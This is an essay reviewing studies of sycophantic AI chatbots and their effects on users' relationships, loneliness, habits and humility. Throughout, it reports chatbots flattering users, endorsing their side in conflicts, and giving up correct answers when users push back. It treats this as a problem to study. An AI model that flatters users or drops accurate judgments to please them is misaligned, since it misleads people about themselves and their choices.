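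Ibrahim and colleagues interpret the same pattern as a sign that people compare their friends with the AI, so the effect depends on how close the AI comes to matching them. That is also possible. An experiment could help test this by adding a chatbot that shows a detailed understanding of the user's situation but disagrees with them. If feeling understood by an AI makes friends seem disappointing, this chatbot should also reduce users' satisfaction with their friends.

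The researchers analysed the preference for AI advice in the same way. Feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of the effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good after them for 34%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the explanations overlap. People who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful, and the researchers can't tell from this analysis which of the two made them want to come back.

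### Whether social friction is worth keeping

*In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary by Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends the friction in human relationships, such as being contradicted by a friend or seeing that you have upset someone. *Science* published it alongside the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She argues that people learn how to behave from other people's reactions, so those who get distorted feedback become worse at dealing with others.

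Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, compare loneliness to hunger because it is unpleasant but prompts people to do something they need to do, like calling a friend they haven't seen for months or accepting an invitation they would normally decline. An AI companion might relieve the feeling without providing the friendship. They also think the effort that friends demand, such as listening when you would rather talk or turning up when it's inconvenient, is part of what makes a friendship last.

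Much of the evidence that Zohar and colleagues cite for the value of difficulty comes from learning and work. For example, people find prose they wrote themselves more meaningful than prose that ChatGPT helped them write. Friendship plausibly works the same way, but that is an inference by analogy. The same research suggests that moderate difficulty helps people and too much overwhelms them, and life in some families is far more than moderately difficult. A teenager whose father mocks him whenever he is upset probably learns mainly to keep quiet.

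The main reply to Perry is that some people have no kind confidant to lose. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Paul Bloom, who co-wrote *Against frictionless AI*, gives the example of an 80-year-old with dementia whose family never visits. A chatbot would talk to this person for hours, however often they repeated themselves. Zohar and colleagues agree that it would be cruel to deny AI companions to people isolated by age or disability. They worry more about adolescents, who are still learning to form relationships and so have more to lose if they miss corrective feedback.

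This reply is a good defence of chatbot company, but not of flattery. A lonely widow can enjoy a chatbot that asks about her garden and remembers her stories even if it doesn't tell her that her estranged son is entirely to blame. She may need honesty more than most people, since she has nobody else to correct her. The effects of flattery also don't seem confined to isolated people. In the three-week trial, people with weaker social networks did not shift detectably more towards AI advice than others did.

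### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Bloom's example assumes that talking to a chatbot makes lonely people less lonely. Three other randomised trials are relevant, though none was designed to test affirmation. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and others at the university. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of using ChatGPT. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid people to stop using AI.

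| Trial | Participants and length | What the researchers varied | Main social result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults, three weeks | Affirmation | Lower social satisfaction with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one; no difference in time with others |
| UBC | 296 students, two weeks | Texting a chatbot, texting a student or keeping a journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
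| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Text or voice, and topic | Very small differences in loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks | Access to AI | Less loneliness and more contact in person without AI |

In the UBC trial, first-year students spent two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting another student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen and validate feelings, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students who chatted with Sam were in a less negative mood afterward than those who wrote in the journal, but two weeks later they were no less lonely than the journal writers.

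The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, because students expressed much less empathy towards the chatbot Sam than towards each other. Julia Freeland Fisher's *The human advantage we're not leveraging* reports that 33% of the students with a human partner kept in touch with them after the trial, while 14% of those with Sam kept chatting to it.

The trial shows that a validating chatbot isn't enough to reduce loneliness in students like these. It can't show whether the validation helped or harmed them, because no group used a less validating version of Sam. The human pairs also had an advantage, because they had met briefly in person before they began texting (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*).

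Fang and colleagues asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day through text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. The chatbot validated users' feelings in 15.5% of its text messages, 10.7% of its expressive-voice messages and 8.7% of its neutral-voice messages, a difference the researchers had not planned. Text users ended the trial very slightly lonelier than voice users who had spent the same time chatting.

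The comparison between text and voice is not good evidence that validation makes people lonelier. Text and voice differ in many other ways, and the expressive voice was more validating than the neutral one without leaving people noticeably lonelier. Using text or voice also affected how long people chatted, and the comparison adjusts for that time, so random assignment no longer fully protects it from bias.

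People who chatted longer each day were lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to chat, and lonely people may simply chat more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same trial, so its results are not independent confirmation. It also analyses more than three million ChatGPT conversations, in which a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average across all users could easily hide an effect on this group.

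A fourth trial, Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), came closer to varying affirmation. It varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user over 20 sessions. Zhao and colleagues cite it among the studies that found little change in psychological well-being. Seeking a relationship is different from flattery, though, because a friend can seek your company and still tell you that you are wrong.

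### Less time with people

Zhao and colleagues blocked more than 30 AI assistants on participants' browsers, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw others in person more often (by 0.18). Their satisfaction with social contact rose by 0.14, but this was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely.

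Flattery about people's private lives can't explain much of this, because only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Most participants mainly used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks. Without it, some took their questions to friends or colleagues instead. But participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. The comparison group gave up AI for a day, which probably reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

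Using AI for any task, even a spreadsheet, could replace some contact with people, and flattery could make the remaining contact less satisfying. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of sycophantic and neutral AIs was poorly suited to detecting the first effect, because both groups of users were scheduled to have the same number of conversations.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period among users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personalities. They surveyed 439 users again after about a year. Those more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the researchers measured that year's chatbot use and social contact in the same survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their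 friends.

Other research is more favourable to AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot had better well-being than students without one. PsyPost describes a comparison in which users of the companion app Replika were less lonely than a control group even after five months.

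Some of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure loneliness, since people often feel better right after a chat. In an interview with 404 Media, one of the researchers called chatbots something like "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human company. The comparison fits the students in the UBC trial, who had many other people on campus to talk to. Dunn thinks AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people such as elderly adults, for whom the alternative may be no conversation at all.

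## Why people return to flattering AI models and what habits this may form

Flattery from a chatbot can change someone gradually only if they keep using it. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) reports that experts think flattery may keep people returning to AI models even though it harms them. In the conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that people were more inclined to use a chatbot again if it had approved of their conduct. But people often don't do what they intend, so it matters what they choose when they have alternatives and what they do over several weeks.

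### Choosing between chatbots

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 people each discussed a personal situation with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Each conversation lasted three turns, the order was random, and participants knew the chatbots only as Models A, B and C. When asked which one they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%.

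People who picked the sycophantic AI were more likely than those who picked the challenging AI to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to and, especially, that it understood them best. They were not significantly more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity. Everyone gave these reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on a vague impression.

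One plausible reason people return to flattering AI models is that they are easy to talk to. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* points out that talking to someone face to face risks saying something they won't like, and that an agreeable chatbot reduces this risk. For example, a man who has stopped speaking to his brother can tell a chatbot about it without seeing a listener look disappointed.

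Three turns are enough for a first impression but not much more. The alternatives were also fairly unappealing, because one never expressed approval and the other looked for flaws. Participants could not choose an ordinary chatbot or a sympathetic one that sometimes disagreed.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain of Duke University, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version was an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic version could criticise gently, and the strongly sycophantic version had to agree even if that made its answers less accurate. In the first of two studies, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions.

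| Version | Correct answers after a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong one | Satisfaction compared with the objective version (five-point scale) | Average exchanges per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 3.57 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | 3.38 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 3.41 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 3.28 |

People liked the objective version least, but they liked the strongly sycophantic version no more than the default. A company that made its chatbot much more sycophantic than this default would therefore make it much less accurate, with no detectable gain in satisfaction. But the study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest gain.

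The accuracy figures come from a separate test that participants never saw, so the table doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed with them. Few people enjoy losing confidence in their opinion, which happened in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default.

The last column shows how many messages people exchanged with the chatbot, which is the study's closest measure of whether they wanted to continue. They could exchange up to seven on each topic but stopped after three or four with every version, and the small differences between versions were not statistically significant.

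In the second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Users of the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, while users of the mildly sycophantic version added seven. The final emails were about equally good, so flattery did no detectable harm here, perhaps because most adults already know how to write a complaint.

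Flattery may keep some people talking much longer than it did in this experiment. Augustin and colleagues report that in the chat logs of people with delusions, conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed a delusion or attributed grand significance to the user, though this is only a correlation.

### What users tell each other about flattery

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, all written in the second half of 2025. Many users found flattery irritating rather than harmful. One complained that ChatGPT praised every technical question before answering it, and another had learned to skim past the compliments. Some told ChatGPT to challenge them, and some switched to a different model.

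Others were grateful for the affirmation, particularly people coping with trauma or isolation. Noshin and colleagues classed about 10% of the discussion as positive towards sycophancy or similar behaviour and about 9.5% as expressing serious concern. One user had come to depend on ChatGPT's praise to believe in a project, and lost all motivation after deciding that the praise was a design feature.

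People can also notice that a chatbot flatters them and keep using it. *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube comments about AI and therapy, quotes a commenter whose chatbot often called their emotional maturity rare. The commenter would ask it, "are you just massaging my ego?"

About 1.4% of the Reddit discussion (roughly 2,000 posts and comments) concerned addiction, and about 0.26% of the users (roughly 140) worried that sycophancy gives people an inflated view of themselves. We can't tell from these figures how common either harm is. The researchers found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so the percentages describe conversations that were already likely to be about flattery. They then counted themes by looking for particular words, which misses people who describe the problem differently and can include people who are joking.

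Many of those who mentioned a harm were also describing other people. One wrote that GPT-4o had convinced people they were the next genius, but didn't claim to have been convinced personally. Counting complaints is an especially poor way to measure inflated self-regard, because someone who wrongly believes they are brilliant has no reason to complain. The true rate among ChatGPT users could be far higher or lower than 0.26%.

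### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. People rarely react this way to a software update, so the protests are good evidence that some users had become attached to GPT-4o.

Users' reactions to losing GPT-4o are weaker evidence that flattery caused their attachment to it. In Cheng and colleagues' counts, its replacement, GPT-5, approved of users even more often than an earlier version of GPT-4o did on ordinary requests for advice. If users wanted only approval, GPT-5 should have satisfied them. They may instead have missed GPT-4o's warmth and particular way of talking. A mental health practitioner quoted by Noshin and colleagues praised GPT-4o for telling people how much courage it had taken to seek help, rather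 than simply calling them wonderful. Some people probably also disliked losing a familiar tool without warning.

### Four weeks with a friendly model

The four-week trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* is the most detailed evidence on how attachment to a chatbot develops. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with its user, for instance by joking, expressing simulated emotions and claiming to have had experiences of its own. The versions ranged from cold and formal to extremely friendly. Each of the 2,028 British participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

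Kirk and colleagues borrowed the distinction addiction researchers make between liking something and wanting it. People usually want what they like, but a smoker can want cigarettes more and more while enjoying them less.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because the relationship-seeking versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were on average about six points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also finished the trial about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had just one conversation, whether the model was relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to this inclination a month later.

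A moderate dose of relationship-seeking had the strongest effects on both enjoyment and attachment, while extreme friendliness put people off. Similarly, Naveed and Fain found that making an already agreeable chatbot more sycophantic did not make people like it more. The level of warmth or agreement that keeps the most users may therefore be one that few of them would complain about. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most effective dose of relationship-seeking.

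They also report that 23% of participants showed "signals of dependency formation", meaning that their wanting rose over the month while their liking fell. This sounds alarming, but it is a smaller share than chance would produce. Their figures imply that wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. If the two changes had nothing to do with each other, the share of people with both would be

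0.68 × 0.41 ≈ 28%.

Liking and wanting tended to rise and fall together, and many of the 23% may be people whose answers varied from week to week. "Wanting" here also means feeling sad when a conversation ended, which is not the same as craving one. It rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

The comparison between versions is more convincing because the researchers randomly assigned people to each version. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want it more while liking it less.

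The researchers also looked for attachment in participants' behavior. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People said goodbye most often to the moderately friendly versions. But they also did so surprisingly often with the coldest, so the friendly versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

People's reliance on the chatbot depended more on what they discussed than on how friendly it was. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether participants wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Friendliness raised reliance by 2.7 points out of 100, while discussing emotional and personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6. The difference between topics grew from about seven points in the first week to ten in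 the fourth.

None of this involved flattery as such, and people may tire more slowly of being told they are right than of a chatbot's friendliness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, especially if it was a friendly version. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, they felt more understood over time, especially by the sycophantic AI. The trials also used different models, schedules and topics, which could explain the difference.

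### Acting on a chatbot's advice

People may also rely on a chatbot by doing what it suggests. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter and 59.5% of the hobby group reported following the chatbot's advice. This suggests that people readily take up a chatbot's ideas whatever the subject.

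Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported acting on the chatbot's advice. People were about as likely to follow recommendations that would have larger or less reversible consequences as they were to follow trivial ones.

People who received advice had slightly lower well-being immediately after the conversation than people who chatted about hobbies, by 0.09 on the researchers' scale, and the two groups were no different at the follow-up. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of the hobby group. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

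Luettgau and colleagues had another AI model score people's conversations with GPT-4o for sycophancy, but they did not vary how much GPT-4o flattered people. The overall score did not predict who followed the advice. When the researchers split the score into parts, they found that people whose chatbot had flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. They looked for this link only after seeing the main result, so it needs confirming. People who seek compliments might also be more suggestible to begin with.

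Following advice is a problem only if the advice is bad. The researchers judged 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful and blocked them before anyone saw them. People can also reject poor advice. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice from an AI when it justified the advice badly. Flattery could make people less likely to reject such advice if it makes a bad justification feel convincing, but neither study tested this.

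Sharma, McCain and colleagues, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that users tended to give higher ratings to those with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were below average where people had apparently acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had written for them, which suggests that some regretted it. People who had apparently acted on false beliefs still gave high ratings. Users may therefore leave when they can see that bad advice went wrong, but stay satisfied while they still hold a false belief.

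### When returning becomes a habit

Psychologists define a habit as a behaviour that a cue triggers with little deliberation, usually because the person has often done the same thing in the same situation. A woman who tells a chatbot about every bad meeting may eventually start typing as soon as she sits down afterwards, before she has decided whether she wants its opinion. Heavy use isn't necessarily habitual, since someone can consult a chatbot ten times a day and make a deliberate choice each time. Addiction is more serious than habit, because people with an addiction find it hard to stop and continue despite considerable harm.

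No study described here recorded what prompts people to open a flattering chatbot or how much they think first. The closest evidence on cues comes from a survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial. A third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. Someone who already has ChatGPT open for work has many occasions to mention a quarrel with their partner, and any of these could become a cue. Nobody has observed this happening, and it is only an inference from where people seek support.

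The researchers arranged the repeated conversations in the trials. Ibrahim and colleagues scheduled four a week and paid participants a $10 bonus for completing all 12. Most participants finished, but that is little evidence of whether they would have come back unprompted. The trials, which lasted three or four weeks, may also have been too short, since many habits take a couple of months to form.

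Most of the evidence that people will return to flattering AI models consists of stated intentions and preferences, which are an imperfect guide to habits. Many people intend to exercise and don't, while others keep checking their phones after resolving to stop. Similarly, a user who says in a survey that they now distrust a chatbot's praise might still use the chatbot every evening.

To find out whether flattery forms habits, researchers could give people free access to a flattering or neutral chatbot for several months and record when they open it. Halfway through, the flattering chatbot would stop flattering. Users who came back only for the praise should soon lose interest, while those with a habit would keep opening it at the usual times, at least for a while. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* notes that research has concentrated on how much students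 use AI and paid less attention to how the AI behaves, and an experiment like this would measure both.

Regular use doesn't always last, even among people who seek out AI companions. Of the 439 Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. The true share could be higher or lower, because nearly two thirds of the original participants did not reply.

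## Whether AI praise can weaken humility and other virtues

A virtue such as humility includes how people think, what they care about and how they react, and it lasts from one situation to the next. Someone can use a flattering chatbot every evening and remain as modest as before. The claim that AI praise damages character therefore goes further than anything the experiments have measured, and its meaning depends on what humility is, which philosophers disagree about.

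### Owning one's limitations

On one account, humility is the right attitude to one's own faults. *Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines intellectual humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, mistakes, a bad memory and a tendency to jump to conclusions. Proper attention means that a limitation comes to mind when it matters. Someone who is bad with figures should remember this when given a budget, but needn't dwell on it at other times.

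Owning a limitation takes more than knowing about it. People who own one admit it, care about it, regret it without becoming hostile, and accept that it causes bad results when it does. Whitcomb and colleagues imagine a newly promoted dean who knows he is terrible at budgets but doesn't own this limitation, because when he overspends drastically, he blames his staff or the recession.

Unearned praise could make it harder for people to notice their limitations and to own them. A writer whose chatbot praises every page may never learn that her dialogue is stiff. If an editor then points it out and the chatbot blames the editor's taste, it gives her an excuse like the dean's for not owning the flaw.

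### Caring little about status

The philosophers Robert Roberts and Jay Wood think humility is an unusually low concern for one's own importance and standing. In *What Is It to Be Intellectually Humble?* (Big Questions Online, 2012), Roberts describes a newspaper editor who goes around announcing how brilliant she is and an insurance salesman who keeps lamenting how bad he is. He considers neither humble, even if the editor is right, because both are preoccupied with how they measure up. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, by contrast, would criticise claims from his own earlier lectures as if a stranger had made them. Roberts thinks Moore cared so much about the truth that he had no interest in protecting his reputation.

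On this account, even deserved praise can do harm. The physicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar thought that many physicists stop innovating because a great discovery convinces them that their way of looking at science must be right. A chatbot that begins each answer by calling the question perceptive shifts the user's attention from the question to themselves, whether or not the compliment is accurate.

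Whitcomb and colleagues object that low concern for status isn't enough for humility. They describe Professor P, a gifted philosopher who loves knowledge and never thinks about impressing anyone, but who doesn't seem humble because he covers up his mistakes or explains them away. Roberts and Wood could reply that he must care how he looks, but he might just be out of practice at facing his mistakes. A flattering chatbot could plausibly produce people like that, and researchers who measured only vanity would miss them.

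### Proper pride

Humility doesn't require a low opinion of oneself. Aristotle contrasts the proud man ("great-souled" in other translations), who deserves great things and claims them, with the vain man, who claims more than he deserves, and the unduly humble man, who claims less. He regards the vain and the unduly humble as mistaken rather than wicked. He thinks undue humility is more common than vanity, and worse, because unduly humble people hold back from fine things they could have done.

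Whitcomb and colleagues fit humility and pride together by treating them as attitudes to different things:

| Attention to, and owning of | Too little | Right amount | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's strengths | Servility | Proper pride | Arrogance |
| One's limitations | Arrogance | Humility | Servility |

Some evidence suggests that the two virtues go together. In *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018) developed a questionnaire based on this account. People who scored higher for humility also tended to be more assertive and to have more "authentic" pride and less hubristic pride.

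The effect of praise should therefore depend on who receives it. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a student who says little in class because she wrongly believes she has nothing to offer, and who needs to own her strengths. In *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity* (2021), Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues recall that when a colleague told the women in his research lab he planned to study humility, they said it was exactly what white men needed more of. They implied that people whom others already belittle may need something else.

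Praise from a chatbot could move the quiet student's opinion of herself closer to the truth, but only by luck, because the chatbot would have given a vain student the same praise. Indiscriminate praise also can't show her which of her strengths are real, so it is a poor way to learn either proper pride or humility.

### The argument from habituation

The argument that flattery changes character as well as opinions begins with Aristotle's account of how people acquire virtues. They become just by acting justly and brave by acting bravely. He notes that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, so how people practise matters. In *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, Gorichanaz (2022) draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor to add that people must also understand why an action is good, and that in time they come to enjoy doing it, which strengthens their commitment.

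Applied to AI praise, the argument runs:

1. Virtues grow through practice.
2. People practise humility by receiving correction.
3. A flattering model replaces occasions for correction.
4. So regular use of a flattering model weakens humility.

Even if people acquire humility through practice, it doesn't follow that they lose it when they practise less. Adults rarely forget how to ride a bicycle, but they do forget languages they stop using. No experiment with chatbots has tested whether humility fades without practice.

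Roberts (2023) gives a reason to doubt that humility resembles either. He treats courage and perseverance as virtues of self-control, but argues that humility doesn't essentially involve any kind of ability. If he is right, there may be no skill to lose through lack of practice. The comparison with a skill works better if humility means owning one's limitations, because people can get better at admitting a mistake without sulking or making excuses.

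The second premise is only partly true. Someone who admits she has never heard of an author is practising humility, even though nobody has corrected her. People can also learn from facts that they are wrong, as players did from the random sequences in Batista and Griffiths' number game. Reis's work on couples suggests that feeling secure helps people be humble too. And correction can teach the wrong lesson. A junior doctor whose boss humiliates her for every error may learn to hide them.

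Roberts and Wood's account requires a different second premise. Roberts suggests in Big Questions Online that people might become humbler by reflecting on humble people, or by immersing themselves in an excellent project that is unlikely to win praise. A flattering chatbot would then do harm by praising work that used to receive no praise. This could happen even to someone who still received plenty of correction.

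The third premise has the most evidence, at least within a conversation, because AI models criticised people who asked for advice much less often than strangers did. But a chatbot replaces correction only if the user would otherwise have been corrected, and many people ask chatbots things they would not have asked a person.

Flattering models withhold correction, but nobody has shown that their users receive less of it overall. People also learn of their mistakes from customers, children and failed recipes. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a sycophantic AI spent about as much time with other people as users of a neutral one did.

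### Moral deskilling

Vallor (2014) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that moral skills can decline when technology leaves people with less practice. Vallor compares this to the machinists and artisans whose skills lost their economic value when machines took over their work, and thinks people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and a virtuous character. The paper's examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

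Green worries mainly about decisions that people hand over to machines, but a user who receives flattery has often decided already. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his father's birthday, and it says yes. He made the decision himself, but he got no practice at answering an objection or noticing what the birthday meant to his father. Vallor's later work, as Gorichanaz summarises it, lists seven practices for cultivating virtue. Of these, flattery seems most likely to disrupt examining oneself honestly and noticing the morally important facts of a situation.

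The evidence that AI praise can weaken humility and other virtues is mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the approving chatbot seldom mentioned the other person's point of view. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI considered the other person's point of view about as much as people who talked to a neutral one.

Vallor also argues that technology could restore or improve moral skills. A chatbot that asked the man how his father had taken it would give him practice his friends might be too polite to provide. In 2014, Vallor thought that market and cultural forces were not pushing technology in that direction. Companies' training of models on users' approval is one example of such a force.

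### Whether flattery teaches bad habits

The philosophers Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits apply Aristotle's ethics to AI in *Programmed to Please*, published in *AI and Ethics* in February 2026. An abstract for Turner's talk on the subject in Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium* calls AI sycophancy an Aristotelian vice that can take the form of both obsequiousness and flattery. In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, a summary for general readers, Eisikovits and Turner explain that "sycophantic" describes a model's behaviour and not its character, since they think AI is not aware of anything, so the character at risk is the user's.

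They argue that flattery fills people with doubt, because someone who is flattered can never be sure their jokes are funny, and that it makes people worse at spotting their own weaknesses. They also argue that a flattering model can't be a friend in Aristotle's full sense, because such friendship requires trust and equality, and a sycophant neither tells the truth nor behaves as an equal. In their view, conversations with a flatterer also teach the wrong habits for dealing with people, who are often boring and have their own opinions.

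The first two harms can affect the same person. Someone who doubts the praise shouldn't be misled by it, but knowing that it is worthless doesn't tell them what is wrong with their work. A comedian who distrusts every laugh, for example, still doesn't know which jokes to cut. In Whitcomb and colleagues' terms, such a person may attend too much to the possibility of having faults and too little to any particular fault.

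The claim about habits is closest to the habituation argument, but Eisikovits and Turner give no evidence for it in their summary. The nearest finding is that users of Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, which doesn't show that they treated their friends any worse.

Eisikovits and Turner make a better case for the value of correction. They cite a historian's view that the Allies gained an advantage in the Second World War because junior officers could tell their superiors what was going wrong with the bombing campaigns. This took courage from the officers and humility from their superiors. A commander used to constant agreement might have been less willing to listen.

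### Why the effect may be small

Adults' characters are fairly stable. People who are more modest than their peers at thirty usually still are at fifty, even after promotions, divorces and bereavements that surely affected them more than a chatbot would. Many managers spend years among deferential subordinates without becoming domineering, so it would be surprising if a few months of praise from a chatbot did more harm to a person's character.

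Stable traits can still change, and psychotherapy shifts some of them within months. People may also stay the same partly because their surroundings do, and an AI model that is available at any hour and never objects changes those surroundings. The stability of traits is a weaker objection for adolescents, whose characters are still forming. But for most adults, it is a good reason to expect any change to be slow and small.

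People may also discount praise that is given too freely, as Conlon and Schwardmann think experienced users do, until "What a brilliant question" means no more than "Dear" at the top of a letter. That would keep the praise from inflating people's opinions of themselves, but the habituation argument applies whether or not they believe the praise. A writer who skips the compliments still hasn't been told that her dialogue is stiff, and discounting them helps her only if it prompts her to ask someone else.

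The most serious objection is that Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of humility in their trial. One reply is that three weeks is too short. Suppose flattery lowered humility by 0.02 standard deviations every three weeks, which is far too little for the trial to detect. If the decline continued at that rate for a year, it would come to

(52 ÷ 3) × 0.02 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations.

This reply is easy to misuse, because the trial is equally compatible with a slow rise in humility, and a small early decline might soon level off. Anyone who expects harm after a year needs evidence from a longer trial.

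A better reply is that the neutral AI took no side, so it probably didn't correct its users much either. If humility depends on correction, neither group got much practice from its chatbot, and there is no reason to expect their humility to differ. Comparing the sycophantic AI with the trial's challenging AI would be a fairer test. If the challenging AI's users ended up no humbler, that would be evidence against the idea that people practise humility by receiving correction, at least from a chatbot.

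### Encouragement, courage and perseverance

Praise might support other virtues even if it did nothing for humility. A first-time novelist needs courage to show anyone her work and perseverance to finish it. Roberts points out that people can persevere out of love of truth, love of humanity or selfish ambition, and that no single motive defines the virtue. So a writer who keeps going because a chatbot praises her work is still persevering, even if love of her subject would be a better reason. Most beginners' work is bad, so readers who praised it only as much as it deserved might discourage people who would have become good.

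This is a strong argument for encouragement, but encouragement doesn't have to be flattery. A woman who finishes a chapter after a week of night shifts deserves praise for finishing it, even if the chapter is poor. False praise of the chapter might also keep her writing, but only while she believes it. The Reddit user who lost all motivation after deciding that ChatGPT's praise was a design feature had relied on that kind of praise.

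Courage also requires some risk, so a writer gets little practice at it by showing a draft to a model that praises everything. This might still be a useful first step if she then shows the draft to a person. If the chatbot remains her only reader, she has avoided the human reaction she was afraid of.

### A writer whose chatbot admires every draft

Suppose this novelist shows every draft to an admiring chatbot for a year. At first, each session improves her mood. Later, she comes to believe that the book is nearly ready, which is understandable if no one else has read it. Then a literary agent rejects the book and explains that the middle third has no plot.

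If she is miserable for a week, asks two friends whether the agent is right, and then cuts eighty pages, she still owns her limitations. The flattery has wasted her time but has not made her less humble. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018) attributes to Norvin Richards the view that humility means not overestimating oneself. On that view, her inflated opinion of the novel already counts against her humility, even though she gave it up as soon as she had good evidence.

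It would be more worrying if she decided that the agent didn't understand literary fiction and asked the chatbot to confirm it, but that would still be one reaction to one painful letter. Whitcomb and colleagues expect a humble person, among other things, to seek help, revise a cherished belief when good reasons appear, and not blame others for their own shortcomings. Her character has changed if she used to behave this way and now regularly doesn't, and if this continues for months after she has stopped using the chatbot. While she still uses it, she may only be repeating what it recently told her.

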